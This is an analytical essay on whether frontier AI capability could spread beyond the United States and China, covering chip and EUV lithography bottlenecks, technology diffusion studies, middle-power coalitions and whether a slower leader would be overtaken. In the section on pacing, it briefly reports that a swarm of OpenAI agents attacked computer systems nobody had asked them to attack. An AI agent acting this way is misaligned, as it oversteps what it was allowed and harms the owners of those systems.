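Advanced chips, like fissile material, are scarce, only a few suppliers can make them, and using them at scale takes big sites that are hard to hide. If a shortage of fissile material slowed the spread of the bomb after its design had stopped being much of a secret, a shortage of chips could slow the spread of frontier AI even though researchers publish and change jobs.

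AI resembles nuclear weapons less once someone has trained a model. A country that stole the plans for a bomb in 1945 still needed plutonium for each bomb it built. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit, and needs far fewer chips to run the model than the developer needed to train it. The compute needed for a given capability also falls several-fold each year, while the amount of material needed for a bomb has not fallen at a similar rate.

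For this reason Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a better comparison than bombs. Academic researchers published two of the central ideas of modern cryptography in 1976 and 1978. It later emerged that cryptographers at Britain's communications intelligence agency had known both since the early 1970s. The British kept their secret well, but it gave them a lead of only a few years, because other people had the same ideas and needed no factory to use them.

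Chips also have far more civilian uses than weapons-grade material does. Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that nuclear technology is specialised and relies on infrastructure that outsiders can observe, while the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply mixed and often work the same way. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. A state project to build superintelligence might be easier to recognise if the government kept it separate from the ordinary economy, but today's frontier developers sell the same models to businesses, governments and the public.

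States would also give up more by abstaining from AI than by abstaining from nuclear weapons. A partly built nuclear weapon is almost worthless, so a state that stops short of one loses little except the weapon, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty still allows it to have reactors. But each advance in AI is useful immediately, so a state that stopped partway would lose income and military uses long before anyone reached AGI. AI agreements modelled on the treaty would have to make up for that loss.

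Private companies also lead the work on AI, whereas the US military controlled the Manhattan Project, and the US government already owned everything it offered to give up in the Baruch Plan. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A government that wanted to stop the race between superpowers would first have to stop its own companies from racing. Those companies also earn money from every customer who uses their technology, which gives them a reason to spread it that the Manhattan Project never had.

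## Why have some technologies stayed with a few producers while others spread?

Selling a technology spreads its use, but not necessarily the ability to make it. Airlines in nearly every country fly jets, yet only a handful of companies make the engines for large airliners. Making some version of a product is also easier than making the best one. China has built jet engines since the 1950s, but its first stealth fighter entered service with Russian engines. The rapid spread of a technology's use around the world is therefore weak evidence of how soon its users could make it, or make it as well as the leader does.

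### How fast use spreads

The best-known measurements of use come from two economists. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. They wanted to know how long after a technology's invention each country adopted it, and they inferred the adoption date from the way use grew afterwards. Without its terms for national income, their equation is roughly

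y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − T)

where y is the logarithm of how much the country uses the technology, t is the year and T is the year of adoption. The last term rises quickly at first and then flattens. In 1920 it adds c/10 a year to growth in a country that adopted in 1910, but only c/50 in one that adopted in 1870. A country whose growth is fast but slowing sharply must therefore have adopted recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data and assumed the same values everywhere. They let a vary, so the method doesn't mistake a country that uses little of a technology for one that adopted it late.

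For merchant steamships and motor ships, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Across all the technologies, the average lag was 47 years and the median 35, based on 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data. The economists dropped most of the other pairs because the equation placed adoption more than ten years before the invention. The version that Comin and Hobijn published in 2010 puts the average lag at 45 years.

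Newer technologies have spread faster. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another had an adoption lag 4.3 years shorter. It took about a century for half the countries to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years for half to adopt personal computers and the internet. Part of this speed-up may be an artifact of the data, which end in 2003. A country that hadn't adopted the internet by then is left out of the average instead of lengthening it. But the trend was almost the same for technologies invented before 1950, where this problem is much smaller, so most of the speed-up is probably real.

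*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, gives updated figures for 31 technologies, with an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 117 years for mechanical spindles, 14 for personal computers, seven for 3G mobile networks and two for 4G. Solar power took 56 years, counting from the first silicon cell in 1954, and electric cars took 37, counting from a 1973 prototype. A recent invention can still spread slowly if it starts out expensive or worse than what people already have.

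None of these studies measures production. The 4G figures count people within reach of a network, and a country can buy the network from a foreign manufacturer. Nigeria's date for steamships and motor ships refers to its merchant fleet, regardless of where the ships were built. The short lags for digital technologies are a reason to expect that people in most countries will use AI soon after its invention, but not that most countries will be able to train a frontier model.

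### Cost, organisation and complexity

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs enough money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruitment, training or operations to suit. If the innovation is very expensive, fewer states adopt it and others look for substitutes, such as an alliance with a state that has it. If it requires an army or navy to reorganise, even some rich states will fail to adopt it.

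Suicide bombing costs little, so on Horowitz's theory its adoption depends mainly on whether a group can accept such a disruptive change. He used a group's age to measure its flexibility. In an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo, critics replied that a group's size would be a better measure and would fit the management research behind the theory. Flexibility has to be measured independently of whether a group adopted suicide bombing, because otherwise anyone could save the theory by calling every adopter flexible.

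Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the main obstacle to copying advanced weapons is their complexity. Scholars had generally assumed that latecomers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. Gilli and Gilli think this was once true of weapons, but that the best ones have become so complex, and so hard to imitate, that copying them no longer saves time or money. They compare two rivalries. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, despite globalisation and modern communications.

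The Gillis' explanation relies partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill gained from practice that people can't fully write down. In an article for War on the Rocks, they quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A spy can copy a drawing of a part, but the drawing may not tell an engineer how to make the part reliably. Gady (2019), who interviewed the Gillis, wrote that they had concluded China would not be able to "steal" its way to the top.

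Two rivalries are weak evidence for a general trend. Complexity isn't the only difference between the cases, since Imperial Germany was also one of the world's leading industrial economies, whereas China was still poor when it began to modernise its air force. A column in The Diplomat (2019) accepts the argument for systems that draw on a very wide industrial base, but objects that many important weapons, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master. A state that can't match its rival's fighters may still make missiles that destroy them on the ground. CNAS (2019) was more doubtful that the American advantage would last. It pointed out that the Soviet Union had never matched American military technology but that China, whose technological abilities were growing as fast as its economy, might.

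### Jet engines and stealth aircraft

The first jet engines spread quickly. Germany flew a jet aircraft in August 1939 and Britain in May 1941. After the war, Britain sold Rolls-Royce Nene engines to the Soviet Union, whose engineers copied them. By late 1950, Soviet fighters with engines based on the Nene were fighting American jets over Korea.

A modern fighter's engine is much harder to copy. The gas that drives its turbine is hotter than the melting point of the metal blades, so manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal with cooling channels inside it. Someone who takes the engine apart can measure a blade but still has to learn how to cast thousands of them without flaws. The engine must also be extremely reliable. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) notes that even a 0.1% probability of failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine.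 It found China behind in engines, stealth and aerospace software, and reported serious problems even with older designs, such as the J-15 naval fighter.

China began developing its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s and took more than 20 years to get it into regular service. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and the early aircraft used Russian engines. But within a few years of the Gillis' article, China was displaying J-20s with Chinese engines. In November 2024 it publicly showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A.

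This progress counts against the claim that China would never catch up, but the title of the Gillis' paper claims only that it hadn't done so yet. The progress also fits their view that imitation is slow, and it doesn't show that China can make the best engines or stealth aircraft. The WS-10 is less powerful than the F-22's engine, and China was still developing the stronger WS-15 when it first put WS-10s in the J-20. Outsiders can't judge from an air show how long an engine lasts or how well an aircraft avoids radar.

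### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmaking has an even narrower bottleneck. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. These machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. An EUV machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, which turns them into hot plasma.

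The idea of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was public long before anyone could sell a working machine. ASML's own history, *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), starts with the Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita in the mid-1980s. The later dates come from the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-1980s | Kinoshita projects the first EUV images |
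| 1997 | An industry consortium begins commercial development; ASML joins in 1999 |
| 2006–2008 | ASML ships demonstration machines |
| 2010 | ASML completes its first full prototype |
| 2017 | ASML ships its first machine for high-volume production |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC begin commercial production with EUV |
| 2020 | TSMC uses EUV for its 5-nanometre process |

ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. Each machine has over 100,000 components, and the company relies on 5,100 suppliers. It bought the maker of its light source and owns nearly a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics and works exclusively for it. ASML's Japanese competitors, Canon and Nikon, never got EUV into commercial production. Even ASML needed investment from TSMC, Intel and Samsung, its future customers, to get through the years before it had an EUV machine to sell. Early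 demand was only tens of machines a year, so a second company would have had to spend a similar amount for a share of a small market.

#### China's attempt

In 2019 the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China, and export controls have kept EUV machines out of the country since. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a Reuters report that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. According to Reuters' sources, the prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

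AI Futures Project expects commercial production to take much longer and treats the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast. It bases this on two comparisons with ASML's history. The industry took 23 years to get from the 1997 consortium to 5-nanometre production. At that pace, China would get there in 2038 if it began in 2015, or in 2044 if its serious effort began in 2021. The second comparison starts from the Shenzhen prototype, which resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. ASML's customers reached 5-nanometre production 12 to 14 years after those machines, so at the same pace from 2025, China would do so between 2037 and 2039.

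These forecasts don't necessarily conflict with the official target, because a machine can make a few working chips long before a factory can make money with it. ASML's own machines took 13 years to get from the first stage to the second.

One company's history is a weak basis for a forecast, though, and China could well be faster. It already knows that tin works, whereas ASML tried xenon first. It can also hire ASML's former staff, and its main state chip fund is investing $48 billion in its current phase. But Chinese suppliers are much less experienced than ASML's. They have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive chemicals that advanced DUV machines use, and have barely begun research on those for EUV. Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to test inferior domestic machines in their factories, which would teach the toolmakers a great deal.

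Other evidence from late 2026 points to a long delay. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that analysts at the bank UBS compared patents on light sources and lasers and put China about where ASML was in 2004. They don't expect a viable Chinese alternative within ten years. In October a Chinese start-up exhibited an EUV light source that it rated at over 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The early machines in ASML's production series had 125 to 150 watts of light, even though ASML measures it further along its path, after some has been lost.

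China is doing better with older machines. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai has begun making immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller patterns. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML shipped 131 in 2025, according to Euronext (2026). The Chinese machine still needs testing, and UBS expects high-volume production in two to five years. AI Futures Project's starting estimate is the mid-2030s, but it uses a higher standard, which is that the machines can make 7-nanometre chips and are in large-scale commercial use.

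Chinese chipmakers can also make some advanced chips without EUV. They split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and print these one after another with imported DUV machines. SMIC used this technique for a 7-nanometre-class phone processor that outsiders examined in 2023, and has since come closer to the density of a 5-nanometre process. According to Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and beyond that EUV is cheaper. Each extra exposure also has to line up with the earlier ones, which helps explain SMIC's low yields. The technique has given China usable AI chips, but Huawei's output is still only a few per cent of Nvidia's.

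### How much being first is worth

The cases so far concern who can produce a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this matters less to national power than most people think. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have uses throughout an economy, and Ding argues that the countries that rise are those that adopt them most widely, even if others invented them. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with making the United States the leading economy.

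*Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review of the book, contrasts this argument with the older theory that a country rises by dominating a few leading industries before its rivals do. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding applies his argument to AI and says that political leaders have focused on the wrong part of the competition. He also thinks the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies through its economy.

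If AGI behaves like electricity, a country that gets it six months after its rival loses little. Electricity took decades to transform factories because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. A government that believed this would have less reason to race and would give up less by accepting a limit. Countries without a frontier developer could also benefit greatly by buying or downloading AI and using it well.

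But AGI might not spread the way electricity did. Ding's cases concern economic growth over decades, whereas in Bostrom's example of AI that rapidly improves itself, a six-month lead is decisive before most businesses have adopted the technology. AGI could also do much of the work of adoption, such as rewriting software and redesigning a company's procedures, so late starters might have far less time to catch up. A government may also fear what its rival could do militarily in those six months, even if the long-run economic effect is small. Ding's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that being first to AGI guarantees lasting economic leadership, but a weaker reason to think that it would bring no dangerous advantage.

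### What makes a technology spread slowly or quickly

Several of the same obstacles slow the spread of jet engine and EUV machine production. Workers need years of practice that no document can replace. The established producer relies on many specialised suppliers, so a new producer has to reproduce their skills too. The equipment is so expensive that only a company with many orders can recover the cost. The established producer also keeps improving while others try to reach its old standard. The cost of the plants that make fissile material probably helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons too.

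A technology spreads quickly if people can copy it as a file, learn the method from a publication or buy a finished product. Sales mostly spread the use of a technology, but they can also help followers become producers. The Soviet Union learned to make better jet engines from engines it had bought, and China's chipmakers rely on deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines that ASML sold them.

AI combines parts from both ends of this scale.

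| Part of AI | What a follower needs to obtain it | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Thousands of suppliers and years of testing in chip factories | One producer since commercial use began in 2019 |
| Advanced chips | Those machines or a costly substitute, plus experienced engineers | SMIC's leading production process is 7-nanometre, which TSMC reached in 2018 |
| Training methods | Papers, knowledgeable staff and enough compute for experiments | Rivals often reproduce a method within weeks or months |
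| Released weights | A download, and chips to run the model | Anyone can have them the same day |

The spread of private weights depends on how well their owners protect them.

Chips are slow to produce, but a country can buy them quickly if producers are willing to sell. Without export controls, China could have bought Nvidia's latest chips as soon as other customers did, much as countries without a telecoms industry bought 4G networks. Even with the controls, China has obtained some chips through smuggling and gained access to others by renting them abroad. A country that can't make its own chips will therefore face a shortage only as long as the producers and their governments keep refusing to sell.

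Training methods spread fast, but some of the skill is hard to write down. A paper can describe a new algorithm without teaching readers how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks. DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei's chips is a likely example. This know-how spreads mainly when people change jobs or when a second team learns by making the same mistakes.

Using released weights requires none of this skill, since the developer's work is already in the file. A follower that downloads them can use and adapt that model, but doesn't gain the ability to make a better one. Building a new frontier model requires chips, methods and skilled people at the same time, so a developer can advance only as fast as it can obtain the scarcest of them, which for Chinese developers has mostly been chips.

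## Could a third country or a small group be first?

Chips are even scarcer outside the United States and China. All other countries together host about 18% of the world's AI compute, and American companies own part of that. These countries include middle powers, which have substantial wealth, talent or a key supplier but no frontier developer of their own. Several of them could still be first if they pooled their resources, as could a small group that found a way to build AGI with far fewer chips.

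### Middle powers together

Countries can save money by developing AI together, because a model costs the same to train however many countries share it, although the cost of running it grows with the number of users (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, their memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership that would train its own frontier models with shared computing, staff and data. It cites the particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The memo has 29 authors, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

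Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, so the authors think a well-funded project could "call home" many of them. They took the names from Google Scholar's ranking of machine learning researchers and counted anyone who met either condition, so a French scientist who has worked in California for 20 years is one of the 87. The count is good evidence that American AI relies heavily on immigrants, but it doesn't show how many would leave. It also gives more weight to people who wrote influential papers years ago than to the engineers who keep today's training runs going.

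Compute is the harder problem. On the memo's figures for October 2025, which come from a database of known clusters, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents. China had 231,000 and the United States about 1.08 million. The authors were counting on the European Union to open five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. Five sites of that size would together hold about as many chips as SpaceX's Colossus 2, which already has some 550,000, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

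Abecassis and colleagues think that existing, planned and "within-reach" capacity is probably enough to produce frontier models in the next few years. But they concede that keeping up with the frontier will probably take significantly more investment. They extend past growth rates to project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. These figures are for one run and one cluster, and a leading developer may pay for several in a year.

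Europe has also been slow to build. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in the gigafactories, while OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took delivery of its first Nvidia chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 of them. A year after those deliveries, nobody had started building a gigafactory, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The study also found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appeared to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

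The Carnegie study estimates how long a large data centre takes from approval to first operation. The last column below shows when a site approved in December 2026 would start operating by those estimates.

| Country | Months from approval to operation | First operation if approved in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | October 2028 |
| United States | 24 | December 2028 |
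| United Kingdom | 34 | October 2029 |
| South Korea | 40 | April 2030 |
| Germany | 42 | June 2030 |

These are rough medians that leave out the search for land and early planning, and the Emirati figure doesn't account for the war with Iran. Until about 2029, a new partnership would have to rely mostly on chips it already had, sites already under construction, or rented capacity.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want America's allies to join a US-led coalition instead of building a rival one. They think a group without the United States would either be too small to compete with China or have to work with governments that don't share its principles. Their financial model compares the returns on a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, so it is better evidence of how quickly countries can build than of whether a determined bloc could train a frontier model at a loss.

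Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, takes seriously the possibility that a small group of countries could be first. He thinks middle powers plausibly have enough energy, talent and money if they commit fully, but none could fund the project or withstand American pressure alone. He considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Tom Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, reports that Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay.

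That is less than the five biggest American spenders were expected to invest in 2026 alone, and Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match their spending. But $125 billion a year is well under 1% of the EU's economic output, so reaching political agreement looks harder than finding the money. Leicht himself thinks the project probably won't happen. If it did, the partnership would start behind the leaders and have to overtake them, which is harder than keeping up.

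### What single countries have built

France's Mistral is the strongest developer outside the two leading powers. Its Mistral Large 4, launched in October 2026, scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, this made it the best model from outside those two powers, though at least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, the best of them 46. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, but that isn't comparable with Mistral's 38 because it was measured on a later version of the index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

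An August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36 on the same index as Mistral's model. CAISI had likened the April version to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. As a rough guess, that would put Mistral about a year behind the leading American models, though CAISI and Artificial Analysis use different tests.

Mistral claims that its model scored 82% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, the highest of any model. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models scored 0% and 1% after declining tasks, so the result doesn't show that Mistral's model is more capable than theirs.

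IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral trained its Large 4 model on only 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, less than 4% of the number at Abilene in December 2025. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that the model scored close to the best Chinese open-weight models, but behind two of them in coding. A skilled team with a small cluster can evidently get within a year or so of the frontier. But Mistral was reaching a level that others had already passed, so its result isn't evidence that such a team could lead.

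Mistral plans to have one gigawatt of computing by 2030, about half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. In December 2026 it agreed to develop European computing capacity with ASML, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron says France has reserved 25 gigawatts of electricity for data centres, but the country had installed only 0.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity by the end of 2025.

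The other programmes are mostly about using or hosting AI. The table draws on Woodward and Rogoyski, who compiled some of their figures from secondary sources, and, for South Korea, on the Carnegie study.

| Country | Built or funded by 2026 | Main weakness as a frontier builder |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open-weight models; about $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024; a planned five-gigawatt campus | American chips, which come with export conditions and limits on work with China |
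| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN, a state-backed company with over $100 billion of planned investment and a target of 2.2 gigawatts | Mostly still plans, and subject to US technology rules |
| Japan | Selected domestic models and computing, as a fallback | Aims at resilience, not the frontier |
| India | Sarvam's models for Indian languages; a supercomputer with Emirati finance | Foreign capital and chips |
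| South Korea | A leading memory-chip industry | No major publicly known AI cluster in operation by June 2026 |

Mistral's model was the best from outside the United States and China, so any model from these five countries that Artificial Analysis had ranked must have scored below 38. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no third state is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. They cite a CNAS index of national AI projects, about 70% of which have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Spending on these partnerships brings in computing power quickly, but much of that computing power remains subject to US export law.

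Britain is a special case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Researchers there could make a decisive advance, and in that sense AGI could come from a third country. But an American company owns DeepMind, so the United States would still have a great deal of power over the result.

### A small group with a cheaper method

These comparisons matter much less if AGI doesn't need enormous computing power. Haydn Belfield explicitly assumes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that growth in compute will keep driving AI progress, as it has for at least a decade. Abecassis and colleagues are less sure. They think further advances, for example in reasoning, may require new algorithms, and that a partnership with less compute should focus on finding them. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* similarly urges middle powers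 to bet on other approaches, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world.

The human brain is a reason to think a much cheaper method exists. It runs on about 20 watts and learns language from far fewer words than a chatbot's training data contains. But this doesn't show how close anyone is to such a method, or whether a small group would find it first.

Small groups have made some of the field's most important discoveries. Vaintrob, in an overview from about 2023, credits Canada with AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the present boom. Three people at the University of Toronto built it using two video-game graphics cards, and Google bought their company the following year. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model a year later. In both cases others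 could soon use the idea, and it became most valuable to whoever could run it at scale.

Most major advances have also come from the places with the most money and computing. Vaintrob reports that of the 22 breakthroughs that the Stanford AI Index committee chose for 2022, 13 came from the United States, five arguably from Britain, one from China and three from international collaborations. The United States also had most of the leading researchers, so these counts don't isolate the effect of compute. But compute helps people find new methods as well as apply them, because a group that can run a hundred times as many experiments can test many more ideas.

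A small group with Mistral's 3,800 chips, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, would need methods about 170 times as efficient as OpenAI's to make up for having less compute. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though much of that served customers, so the gap in research compute is smaller. If the whole field's methods improve tenfold a year, as IFP suggests they may, a group would have to be more than two years ahead of everyone else to make up a 170-fold gap (12 × ln(170) / ln(10) = 27 months). At MIRI's higher estimate of 60-fold a year, it would have to be 15 months ahead.

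The group would also have to keep its method secret until it had finished. If it published the idea or sold a product that revealed it, the large developers could probably copy it within months, as several did with OpenAI's o1, and run it on 170 times the compute. But secrecy would leave the group without customers to pay for the work. Its best chance would be an idea so powerful that one modest training run produced AGI, with no useful intermediate product for others to notice.

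That could happen, but no past advance in the field has been so large, and Leicht scorns governments that base their plans on one. He expects Europe's exploratory research to produce results only after American companies have deployed superintelligence. His objection depends on the present approach reaching superintelligence soon, which supporters of other methods doubt.

The group might also be American or Chinese. If five people in California built AGI on rented chips, they would show that it doesn't take a giant company. The US government would still have jurisdiction over them, though it might not know about them.

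### How the date changes the answer

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because they use different definitions. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, asks when an AI will pass particular sets of tests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a much more demanding definition. Superforecasters are people with strong records of predicting world events.

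| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system that passes a conversation test, does well on school mathematics and quickly learns a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and can direct a robot to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
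| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. The panel's median estimate is an 80% chance that most of its members will agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Combined with the dates, this implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Abecassis and colleagues report that many experts expect superhuman general AI within five to ten years, but call such claims highly uncertain.

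If AGI comes within about five years, today's distribution of chips, money and developers is the best guide to who would build it first. A middle power that approved a large site now would have perhaps one to three years to use it before AGI arrived, and would still need a developer able to overtake the leaders.

If AGI arrives near 2050, new producers would have far more time to emerge. In 2002 Nvidia made chips for video games, and OpenAI would not be founded for another 13 years. South Korea's Samsung entered the memory-chip business in the early 1980s and led the market about ten years later.

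The order of countries in AI has already changed faster than that. Vaintrob reports that in 2022 the United States produced 16 significant AI systems, Britain eight and China three. Projecting those numbers forward would have wrongly put Britain second today. Investment was a better guide, because China was already second that year, with $13.4 billion against $47.4 billion in the United States. By that measure, the UAE and Japan are the middle powers to watch, as they account for over two-thirds of the investment disclosed in the CNAS index.

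A late date would also make it more likely that AGI comes from a method that needs less compute. If developers had used hundreds of times today's compute and still had no AGI in the late 2030s, compute probably wasn't what they lacked. Today's chip shares would then be a poor guide to who will be first, because they would be out of date and would measure the wrong thing. But more time doesn't guarantee new producers. A few companies have dominated large jet engines for decades, and AI that speeds up AI research could widen the leaders' advantage long before anyone calls it AGI.

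### Evidence against the claim

The clearest evidence against the claim would be an important new capability that appeared first in a third country's model and that American and Chinese developers then had to copy. Evidence that more compute no longer produced better models would also weaken it, for instance if developers with ten times their rivals' compute no longer did better on private tests. A cluster of several hundred thousand advanced chips controlled by a middle power's own developer would weaken it too, especially if the US government couldn't cut off its supplies.

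Announcements deserve much less weight. The EU's gigafactories had a budget, a timetable and 76 interested parties, but more than a year later construction had still not begun. Outsiders could detect a real attempt to build at that scale years in advance from its chip orders and power connections. A small group whose method needed little computing power would need neither, so outsiders might get no warning.

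## If the leader slowed down, would the followers overtake it?

If American developers slowed down, China is the only country likely to overtake the United States in the next few years. Its best models are only months behind, and many Americans conclude from this that their country must not lose any time. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has made a similar argument in opposing calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

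### The lead as a limit

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow down but accepts part of this argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for "pacing", which means improving models more slowly without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which has made progress much faster since the summer of 2026. The other is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time making AI systems do what people intend.

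He also thinks democracies can slow down only so much by themselves. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that this pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If they slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pass them. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he proposes, including chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation.

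Anthropic's 2026 safety policy similarly ties pausing to having a significant lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he writes in the same essay that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That is less than the year or two he would like to gain, so under his own condition the United States couldn't gain all of it unless its lead grew or China slowed down too.

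### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is 6.5 months ahead and stops completely. A follower advancing at the leader's old pace would catch up in 6.5 months, and one advancing at half that pace would take 13 months.

If the leader only slows down, the time depends on the difference between the two paces:

months until level = L / (v − u)

Here L is the lead in months, v is the follower's pace and u is the leader's new pace, both as fractions of the leader's old pace. If the leader is still at least as fast as the follower (u ≥ v), the follower never catches up.

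| Follower's pace | Leader stops | Leader at half pace | Leader at three-quarters pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6.5 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarters | 8.7 months | 26 months | Never |
| Half | 13 months | Never | Never |

Amodei's condition is about how long the leader can delay a dangerous capability without letting the follower reach it first. If the leader would reach that capability in 12 months at its old pace, a follower 6.5 months behind has 18.5 months of progress to make. At the leader's old pace, the follower gets there in month 18.5, so the leader can delay by 6.5 months. At three-quarters of that pace, the follower needs almost 25 months, and the leader can delay by nearly 13. At half that pace, the follower needs 37 months, and the leader can delay by 25.

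Amodei's condition is right if followers keep to the old pace, too strict if they slow down when the leader does, and too generous if they speed up. A follower moving 25% faster than the leader's old pace would arrive in just under 15 months, so the leader could delay by less than three months.

### Does a slower leader slow the followers?

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis arguing that followers would slow down if the leader did. The author compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to face less wind. Chinese developers learn from American models, methods and data, and a slower leader gives them less to learn from. The author concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, and that the United States therefore may not need an agreement with China to regulate AI.

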